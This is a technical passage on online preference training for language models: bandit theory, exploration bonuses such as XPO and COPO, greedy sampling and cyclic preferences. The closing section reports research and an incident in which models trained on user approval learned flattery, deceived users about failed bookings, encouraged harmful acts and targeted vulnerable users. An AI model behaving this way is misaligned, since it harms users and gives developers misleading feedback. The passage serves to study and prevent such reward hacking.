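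Asking only about current behaviour has a drawback too, because it can fail to correct mistakes like the one about response B in the earlier example. Local feedback was enough for the robots because they could reach good behaviour through a series of small improvements. When a better response is far from anything the policy now produces, the developer also needs some form of exploration.

### Fitting the reward model and policy together

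Some methods go further and treat the reward model and policy as one fitting problem. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, choose the reward parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$w\,L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(r_\theta),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$. The term $L_1$ measures how well that policy reproduces human demonstrations, and $L_2$ measures how well the reward explains the comparisons. If $w = 0$, the policy has no influence on the fit, and the problem splits into the two usual stages of fitting a reward model and then training a policy. With a positive $w$, each change to the reward changes the policy, which changes how well the demonstrations fit. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two and needs more computation. It performed better than the standard pipeline,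 especially when one kind of data was scarce or poor, but it reuses existing data and has no rule for collecting more.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online version that uses the policy to collect new comparisons in each round. The reward fit includes an exploration bonus, and fitting the reward and optimizing the policy can be merged into a single policy update. The developer then doesn't need to schedule reward refits separately and only has to decide how many labels to collect before each update.

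Other recent methods keep a separate reward model and update it alongside the policy. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy writes critiques of responses, and a second model scores the critiques. At each iteration, the second model first trains on examples with human feedback, then scores the rest of the data for the policy, so the policy never learns from scores that are a step out of date.

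*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) instead lets the reward model improve itself on groups of responses from the current policy, without new human labels. Such an update can make better use of what the reward model has already learned, but it adds no information about what raters think of a new kind of response. It can therefore replace some refits, but not new labels.

### How few rounds are enough

Bandit theory suggests that a learner needs surprisingly few updates. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, study a dueling bandit with $K$ arms in which the learner must commit to a whole batch of comparisons before it sees any of the answers. It may use at most $B$ batches for $T$ comparisons. Their simplest algorithm sets $q = T^{1/B}$ and works as follows:

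1. In round $r$, it compares every pair of remaining arms about $q^r$ times.
2. It removes any arm that clearly loses to another.
3. It repeats the process with $q$ times as many comparisons per pair.

An arm that loses to the best one by a margin of $\epsilon$ needs about $\log T/\epsilon^2$ comparisons before the loss is clear. Since the learner can act only at the end of a round, it may use up to $q \approx T^{1/B}$ times as many. Each comparison adds about $\epsilon$ to the regret, so the regret from that arm is of order $q\log T/\epsilon$ for each opponent. Waiting for the end of a round therefore multiplies regret by about $T^{1/B}$.

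| Rounds $B$ | Factor $T^{1/B}$ for $T = 200{,}000$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 447 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 8 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 3,125 | 1.004 |

With about $\log T$ rounds, which is 12 here, the learner nearly matches one that updates after every comparison. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the $T^{1/B}$ factor, apart from a term of order $B^2$. If the rewards are linear and the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, even fewer updates can be enough. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) cites several algorithms that achieve the best worst-case regret with on the order of $\log\log T$ updates, which stays in single figures for any realistic budget.

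These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind study, where online updating still had an advantage over eight refits. One difference is that the theory uses short rounds at first and longer ones later. With 200,000 labels and eight rounds, that schedule would update the reward model after about 5, 21, 97, 450, 2,100, 9,500, 43,000 and 200,000 labels. The first four updates would be useless for a reward model that needs 2,000 comparisons to learn anything, but the fifth and sixth would come long before periodic training's first refit at 25,600. A developer who can run only a few refits should therefore make most of them early.

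A second difference is that the bandit's arms are fixed and all available from the first round, so updating only helps the learner choose among them. When a language model's policy improves, it produces responses that raters could not have compared before. The theory omits this benefit, so it probably understates the value of frequent updates in preference training.

The theory also assumes that preferences stay the same. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that if an adversary can change the rewards over time, any algorithm with $B$ batches has regret of order at least $T/B$. For 200,000 comparisons, $T/B$ is 25,000 with eight batches and 64 with 3,125. Real preferences rarely change in the most harmful way possible, but a developer who expects them to drift has a reason to update the reward model often, even if a few updates would be enough for stable preferences.

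## Adjusting the policy so that it keeps learning

In online training, raters compare responses that the current policy generates, so each policy update affects which responses they see next. An update can make a response so rare that raters rarely correct its mistaken score, as with response B in the earlier example. A good response can also be missing from the start because the reference policy rarely produces it.

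### Coverage and the KL penalty

Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.0001, and its reward is 5 points higher than that of every other response to the prompt. It appears once in 10,000 samples on average, or once in 5,000 queries with two samples each. When the reward model has learned the correct score, the best penalised policy multiplies the response's probability by $e^{5/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, this gives

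$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{5}}{0.9999 + 0.0001\,e^{5}} \approx 0.015.$$

| $\beta$ | Probability under the best policy | Increase over the reference probability | Loss per use if nobody discovers the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 146 times | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 6,900 times | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 10,000 times | 4.1 |

The last column is the difference in the penalised objective between the best policy and the reference policy.

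*Coverage* is the extent to which the policy that generates the queries produces the responses that the best policy would use. One measure is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the generating policy. A high ratio means poor coverage. In the example, this ratio is 146 with $\beta = 1$ and about 10,000 with $\beta = 0.1$.

A strong penalty makes poor coverage less harmful in two ways. It reduces the loss from never finding the rare response, because the best policy would seldom use it anyway. It also limits the effect of errors in the reward model. If the reward model wrongly scores the response one point below the others, the response appears once in 27,000 samples with $\beta = 1$, but once in 220 million with $\beta = 0.1$. However, the penalty does not make the response more frequent before a rater has seen it.

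In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use the term *passive exploration* for sampling from the current policy and relying on chance to produce something new. They prove that online DPO can fail this way even with two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a penalised value at least 1/8 below the best. That is about 134,000 rounds with $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion with $\beta = 0.005$. This happens because, as in the example, the better response starts out so rare that the learner may never try it.

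### Exploratory preference optimisation

Xie and colleagues' remedy is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round:

1. The learner draws a prompt, one response from the current policy and one response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy.
2. A rater compares them, and the learner adds the result to its data.
3. The learner chooses the policy that minimises

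$$\alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, where $y_i^+$ won comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ lost it. The first sum, weighted by $\alpha$, is the exploration bonus. It rewards the policy for making the reference policy's responses less likely. Since probabilities must add up to one, other responses become more likely.

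The bonus is a form of optimism because, among the policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, it favours the one that implies the highest attainable value. For the best penalised policy, $\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ equals $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)$ plus $(r(\tilde y) - V)/\beta$, where $V = \beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest penalised value any policy could achieve on the prompt. A low probability for an ordinary response therefore implies a high $V$.

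In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, suppose one policy treats all responses as equally good and a second treats the rare response as 5 points better. The second policy makes every ordinary response 3.2 times less likely, which lowers the bonus term by $1.16\alpha$ for each past comparison. If no rater has judged the rare response, the DPO loss is the same for both policies, so XPO chooses the second. That policy produces the rare response 69 per cent of the time, so a rater will probably judge it in the next query instead of after thousands of queries. If the rater prefers an ordinary response, the second policy's DPO loss rises by 4.3 relative to the first's. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 100 past comparisons, the second policy's advantage in the bonus term is only 1.16, so this one judgment is enough to make XPO choose the first policy instead.

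XPO's guarantee follows from this pattern. An optimistic policy either performs well or generates the responses that expose its error. How often it can be wrong depends on a quantity called *coverability*. For a given distribution over responses, take the largest ratio of any candidate policy's probability for a response to that distribution's probability for it. Coverability, $C$, is the smallest value of this ratio that any distribution can achieve. With two responses it is at most 2, because an even split covers both, however rare one of them is under the reference policy. After $T$ comparisons, the penalised gap of the best policy found so far is at most of order

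$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

ignoring logarithms of $T$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $V_{\max}$ limits how far any of them can move from the reference policy. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, unlike the number of rounds that online DPO can need.

The guarantee is still far from practical for language models. If any of a million responses could be the best and there is a candidate policy for each, $C$ is a million. With a reward range of 5, $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000. The theorem also assumes that the best policy is among the candidates and that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

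Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three large rounds and a preference model as the rater. After the third round, XPO had a length-controlled win rate of 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. XPO's accuracy in grade-school mathematics was 76.0 per cent, compared with 72.9 without the bonus. However, they warn that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's advantage on either chat benchmark.

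### Count-based exploration

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, give a larger bonus to responses that the learner has seen less often. Their method, count-based online preference optimisation (COPO), maximises

$$-\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

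where $N(x,y)$ counts how often response $y$ to prompt $x$ has occurred in the data. With $\lambda = 1$, a new response earns a bonus of 1 and a response with 99 past occurrences earns 0.1. This is the upper-confidence-bound rule from the bandit problem, applied to a policy instead of a single arm.

Exact counts are useless for language models because the same long response almost never occurs twice. COPO therefore estimates counts with a small network that takes as input a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. Each time a response occurs, the learner assigns it a list of random labels, each $+1$ or $-1$, and trains the network to predict them. Because the labels are random, the best prediction for a response that has occurred $m$ times is the average of its $m$ lists. The square of each entry in that average has an expected value of $1/m$, so outputs with large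 magnitudes indicate a rare response. Similar responses share their counts because the network gives them similar outputs.

COPO runs in rounds:

1. The current model writes one response to each prompt in a new part of the dataset.
2. A ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset, and the learner keeps the best and worst.
3. The learner trains the counting network, then updates the policy with the objective above.
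4. The new policy becomes the reference policy for the next round.

The last step weakens the KL penalty over time. In the rare-response example, one round with $\beta = 1$ raises the probability to 1.5 per cent. A second round that starts from that policy and uses the same reward estimates raises it to 69 per cent, the same probability that one round with $\beta = 0.5$ would give.

Bai and colleagues prove that an optimistic learner's regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ if the reward is linear in $d$ known features. The bound includes a factor of $2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}$, where $B$ limits the length of the weight vector. This factor is already about 150 when $B = 5$. The proof covers the linear learner with exact confidence intervals, but COPO itself uses DPO and estimated counts.

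After three rounds, COPO with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.2 per cent for online DPO. With Llama 3, COPO reached 35.5 per cent and online DPO 33.2. The strength of the bonus, $\alpha$, had only a moderate effect. On Llama 3, COPO's win rate was 33.8 per cent with $\alpha = 0.01$, 35.5 with 0.1 and 34.8 with 0.5. Zephyr's win rate fell slightly in the last round as its responses grew longer, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus favours long responses because they look new.

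The next table shows each method's lead over DPO after every round, in percentage points on the same benchmark.

| Method and model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| COPO, Zephyr | +5.9 | +5.1 | +4.7 |
| COPO, Llama 3 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 |

The first-round responses come from the starting model, so the bonus cannot yet have improved the data. But COPO's lead is largest in that round, which suggests that much of the lead comes from some other effect of the bonus on training. XPO's lead grows with each round, as it should if exploration produces better data, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

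Both bonuses may also be weak in practice for the rarest responses. Training changes a policy in many small steps. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, either bonus raises an unseen response's score at each step in proportion to the response's current probability, so the score of a response with a probability of 0.0001 rises very little at first. A language model can do better only if raising the probability of other responses also raises that of the rare one, which is possible because they share the same weights.

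### Optimism with uninformative comparisons

In a standard bandit, trying an uncertain arm reduces the uncertainty about its reward. Comparing two responses reduces only the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards. Li and Yan (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that existing optimistic methods often choose pairs whose comparison doesn't reduce the uncertainty that matters most.

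Li and Yan first critique VPO, a 2024 method that draws both responses from the current policy. Comparisons only give differences in reward, so VPO measures rewards relative to the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. They consider three equally likely responses, where $a_0$ has a reward of 1, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have a reward of 0, and the calibration policy mostly produces $a_0$. If the first query compares $a_1$ with $a_2$, there is no data on how either compares with $a_0$. The most optimistic guess consistent with the data is that one or both are far better than $a_0$. The policy then almost stops producing $a_0$, so nearly all further comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which can't correct the guess.

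With probability at least 0.16, this leaves the policy at least 0.5 below the best value for up to $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that the learner's assumptions allow. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds, even though there are only three responses to choose from.

XPO and a similar method, SELM, avoid this problem by always drawing one response from the reference policy. Li and Yan's second example shows the drawback. The reference policy almost always produces $a_0$, which has a reward of 0, and produces each of two good responses with probability $1/\kappa$. The good responses have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max} - 2$. With $r_{\max} = 10$, the better one loses to $a_0$ once in 22,000 comparisons and the other once in 3,000. Comparing them with $a_0$ therefore gives almost no information about which is better,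 although the better one would win 88 per cent of direct comparisons between them.

Li and Yan prove that the gap can stay above 0.01 for $\min\{\kappa,\ \tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}\}$ rounds, which is 10,000 if $\kappa = 10{,}000$. This objection is weaker than the one to VPO, because the loss is tiny compared with a reward range of 10 and the proof guarantees it only with probability 1/64. But the result shows that some exponential dependence on the reward range comes from XPO's sampling scheme rather than from a loose step in the analysis. Xie and colleagues had attributed the exponential factor in their bound to the Bradley-Terry model.

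The scheme that Li and Yan propose compares the current policy with the previous one:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and have a rater compare them.
2. Fit the reward to all comparisons so far, with a bonus for rewards under which some policy could greatly improve on the current one.
3. Compute the best penalised policy for that reward.

As the policy improves, new candidates have to beat a better response. In the second example, the learner soon compares the two good responses with each other, and each answer is informative.

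For $A$ responses and no prompts, Li and Yan prove that regret grows at most as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with a factor of $\kappa^\beta$ and other factors that are polynomial in $A$, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$. Here $\kappa$ measures how strongly the reference policy favours responses that people like much less. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\kappa^\beta$ is only 2.5 and regret grows roughly as $T^{0.52}$. Regret grows faster with a stronger penalty, reaching $T^{2/3}$ at $\beta = 1$. They conjecture that removing the exponential factors unavoidably slows learning.

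The polynomial factors are still large. Even with $\beta$ close to zero, the bound includes $A^2\sqrt{T}$, so it is no better than the trivial limit on regret until $T$ exceeds about $A^4$. This threshold is 65,536 rounds for 16 responses and a trillion for 1,000. To be useful for language models, the result would have to extend to prompts and to responses with related rewards.

### When greedy sampling is enough

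Other theorists have concluded, more reassuringly, that the KL penalty makes learning easier and may remove the need for a bonus. Their argument starts from the earlier result that, on the penalised objective, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. When the errors in the estimated rewards are small, this loss is proportional to the square of the error.

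Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their true rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 1$. If the learner estimates the difference as 1.2, its policy loses 0.0037. Halving the error, with an estimate of 1.1, cuts the loss to about a quarter, 0.00095. Estimation errors shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ labels, so the loss shrinks as $1/n$. Summing $1/n$ over $T$ rounds gives total regret of order $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in an ordinary bandit. Without the penalty, the learner always picks whichever response looks better, so a small error can reverse its choice.

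*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) turns this into a bound on the number of samples. With a two-stage sampling strategy, reaching a penalised gap of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\ \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right\},$$

up to a factor for the complexity of the reward functions, where $D$ measures the reference policy's coverage. Ordinary bandits need order $1/\varepsilon^2$. But coverage doesn't disappear from the problem. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $D = 10$, the coverage term is 10,000, and it is the larger of the two until the target gap falls below 0.001.

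*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that the benefit ends when the penalty is weak. For $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, its algorithm has regret of at most order $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$, and no algorithm can do better than order $(K/\beta)\log T$. Under a weak penalty, the rate returns to about $\sqrt{KT}$. Ignoring logarithms, the two rates cross at $\beta = \sqrt{K/T}$, which is 0.04 for 16 arms and 10,000 rounds. These results assume a finite number of arms and a learner that observes rewards directly, so Li and Yan's problem of uninformative comparisons does not arise. The algorithm is a variant of the upper-confidence-bound rule, so it still explores optimistically.

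*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the optimism as well. In each round, the learner draws one response from the policy that is best under its current estimates and one from the reference policy, then refits those estimates to all the comparisons. It uses no bonus or confidence intervals, yet its regret also grows as $\log T$.

Greedy choice fails in the ordinary two-armed bandit because the learner can abandon an arm for good. A KL penalty prevents this. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy keeps every response's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its reference probability. The learner therefore never stops producing a response that the reference policy can produce, and drawing samples from the reference policy itself gives each response another chance of being sampled.

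The greedy learner's regret bound has an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 with $\beta = 1$, 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$ and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ with $\beta = 0.02$. Li and Yan cite a $\beta$ of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, although its rewards may have had a different range. Wu and colleagues also assume that the true preferences belong to a known, finite set of candidates, though they say they can extend this to infinite sets. Their simulations used six actions and $\beta = 1$, where the best policy must be close to the reference policy. Even there, the greedy learner had slightly higher regret than the optimistic ones.

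The greedy result is therefore compatible with Xie and colleagues' warning about passive exploration. Both contain an exponential in $1/\beta$, which is harmless when the penalty is strong but becomes enormous as it weakens. A greedy learner needs about 5,000 queries on average to see the rare response for the first time. By then it has lost a total of about 70 units of value when $\beta = 1$, about 2,900 when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 20,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

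A developer can partly check which case applies by drawing a few hundred responses from the reference policy and having raters judge them. If some are excellent, greedy sampling will find more like them and a bonus will add little, which may be why XPO and COPO bring only small gains on chat benchmarks. If none are excellent, the developer can't tell whether the model already does as well as it can or its best responses are too rare to appear in the sample.

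### When preferences form a cycle

Every method so far in this section, except Wu and colleagues', has assumed that a single reward explains the comparisons. The earlier cycle among three responses violated that assumption, and such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose that 35 per cent of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 20 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 45 per cent C, A, B. Then A beats B in 80 per cent of comparisons, B beats C in 55 per cent, and C beats A in 65 per cent.

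If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score, about 0.07 above C and 0.55 above B, because A wins the most comparisons. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.01$, the best penalised policy produces A 99.9 per cent of the time, although most raters prefer C to A. More labels on the same pairs would not change this. A learner that always switched to the response that beats its current one would cycle from A to C to B and back to A.

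Munos and colleagues' Nash learning replaces the reward with a game. Two policies each produce a response to the same prompt, and each tries to win the comparison while staying close to the reference policy. Wu and colleagues write the first policy's payoff as

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

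where $y_1$ comes from $\pi_1$ and $y_2$ from $\pi_2$. The second policy tries to make this as small as possible. The game has exactly one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies that neither side can improve by changing its own, and both sides use the same policy there:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The equilibrium policy has the same form as the best policy for a reward, except that the reward of a response is its win rate against the equilibrium policy itself.

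| Response | Bradley-Terry policy, $\beta = 0.01$ | Equilibrium, $\beta = 0.1$ | Equilibrium as $\beta$ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 30% | 10% |
| B | less than 0.1% | 19% | 30% |
| C | 0.1% | 51% | 60% |

The last column shows the von Neumann winner, which no response beats more than half the time. A, which the Bradley-Terry model ranks highest, gets the smallest share because C is common in the equilibrium and usually beats A.

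The greedy learner also works for this game. Wu and colleagues measure a policy by its payoff against its strongest opponent, and prove that regret on this measure grows as $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for an earlier optimistic method. The factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ remains, and so does the problem of coverage, because the learner still has to find a good response that it rarely produces. The rare response from before, with a probability of 0.0001 and a reward 5 points above the rest, beats every other response 99.3 per cent of the time. The equilibrium policy therefore produces it 1.4 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 66 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

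Without a single reward, the developer also has to learn more. If rewards exist and A beats B and B beats C, the developer can work out how A compares with C without labels for that pair. With cyclic preferences, the comparison between A and C needs its own labels. For 16 unrelated responses to one prompt, a reward model has 15 differences to learn, while a general preference model has 120 win rates. A policy that keeps producing only two or three of those responses will leave most of the 120 untested.

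## Long-term effects on people that a bandit leaves out

The methods described so far treat a rating as a noisy report of fixed preferences. This assumption fails when a response has consequences that appear only after the person rates it, or when a series of responses changes the person giving the ratings.

### A flattering answer and a plain one

Suppose an assistant can either flatter a user or answer plainly. Users rate a flattering answer 0.9 on average and a plain one 0.7. Each flattering answer also has a 10 per cent chance of permanently moving the user into a state where every answer is worth 0.3, perhaps because the user has stopped checking the assistant's advice. Each later answer counts 0.95 times as much as the one before.

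Always answering plainly is worth $0.7/(1-0.95) = 14$. Once a user has moved, the remaining answers are worth $0.3/0.05 = 6$. The value $F$ of always flattering therefore satisfies

$$F = 0.9 + 0.95\,(0.9F + 0.1 \times 6),$$

which gives $F \approx 10.1$. A single flattering answer gains 0.2 immediately and loses $0.1 \times 0.95 \times (14-6) = 0.76$ on average later.

A bandit that scores immediate approval counts the gain from flattery but not the later harm, so it flatters. More ratings of the same kind won't correct this, because flattery is rated 0.2 higher before the user's state changes and no lower afterwards. With these numbers, a planner that models the user's state answers plainly, but it would also flatter if the chance of harm were below about 2.6 per cent or if the discount factor were below about 0.83. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term *alignment myopia*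 for relying on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences.

An experiment can reveal the harm if it gives each user only one style of answer and lasts long enough. Flattered users give higher approval than other users for the first four answers and lower approval from the fifth onwards, but their total approval doesn't fall behind until the tenth. If the chance of harm is 3 per cent, which still makes flattery the worse plan, the total doesn't fall behind until the thirtieth answer. Even a long experiment would miss the harm if users kept giving high ratings after they had moved.

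### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when it is trained on users' approval. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. They used KTO, a training method that resembles DPO but learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of pairs.

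The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged simulated users who wanted support for violence or drug use and approved when they got it. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to agree with extreme political views.

These conversations had only one or two steps, so the model could learn manipulation without planning far ahead. The therapy and political conversations had a single step, which makes them contextual bandits. Modelling the future would not fix the feedback in those cases, because the rating was already a poor measure of the answer's value.

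In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. A contextual bandit has the same incentive because it chooses the best response for each context separately. Good feedback from the other 98 per cent therefore doesn't protect a user whom the model can identify. Having few vulnerable users may slow the learning, but it doesn't change which policy earns the most approval.

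Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed in standard safety data, which helped little even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data.
- They had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often did not change after training. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model.

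All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) later provided some evidence from real users. It examined thumbs-up ratings of conversations in which a language model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users rated these conversations higher than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when the model had actually distorted value judgements or actions, but still above average when it had distorted beliefs. People who have come to believe something false may have no reason to complain. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

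Paid raters can have similar biases. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that, in 48 per cent of cases, 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, and that preference datasets rewarded this kind of sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens such a bias. They divide the possible responses to a prompt containing a false belief into those that agree with the belief and those that don't. The best KL-penalised policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so agreement becomes more common exactly when this weight, averaged under the starting model, is higher for agreeing responses than for the rest. This amounts to comparing average rewards when the penalty is strong, but a few very high rewards can decide the outcome when it is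 weak.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them otherwise. Every correction scores 1. One agreeing response in ten scores 2 and the rest score 0, so agreeing responses average 0.2. Training lowers the rate of agreement to 38 per cent with $\beta = 1$, but raises it to 85 per cent with $\beta = 0.25$. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward of agreeing responses by just enough to keep agreement from rising. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already has.

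### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

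The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback had probably increased the sycophancy further, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

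Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

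OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Neither account says how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal, or measures any lasting change in users. The case is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but the model was in use too briefly to reveal much about long-term effects.

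### Rating answers after simulated consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating after the person knows what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the later events instead of waiting for them. In their main test:

1. A simulated user asks a shopping assistant about three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see every product's features, but the user can't.
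2. The user buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, shows whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. A simulated rater compares two such interactions, including their outcomes, and the assistant trains on the answer.

In ordinary RLHF, the rater has to guess the outcome from the conversation, so the assistant can improve its rating by raising false hopes. When the rater has hindsight, a false claim can still lead to a bad purchase, but the rater sees that the purchase was bad before giving a rating.

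Each task had 11,000 comparisons. True utility is −1 if the user buys a product without the required feature and 0 if the user buys nothing. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 assistant trained with PPO.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
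| After outcomes simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer assistant on 200 people. Participants' immediate ratings were 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the hindsight version. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively. Regret rates were 64 per cent for the first version and 23 per cent for the second. A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would therefore have had almost no indication of which version was better.

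Using the less accurate simulator removed only part of the benefit. According to Liang and colleagues, its errors do limited damage because they don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them. But the simulator only had to report whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting how a year of advice will affect someone's career is much harder, and an error that consistently favours one kind of advice would still bias training.

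Liang and colleagues also checked the simulated rater against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. Its judgement matched the majority's in all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to establish high accuracy, because a rater that matched the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

How far ahead the simulation must look depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. If it covers $N$ further steps and rewards lie between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, the error in comparing two policies is at most

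$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the flattery example, where rewards range from 0.3 to 0.9, the plain policy is better by about 3.9. The bound falls below that difference after 22 further steps, so an accurate simulation of that length will rank the two policies correctly.

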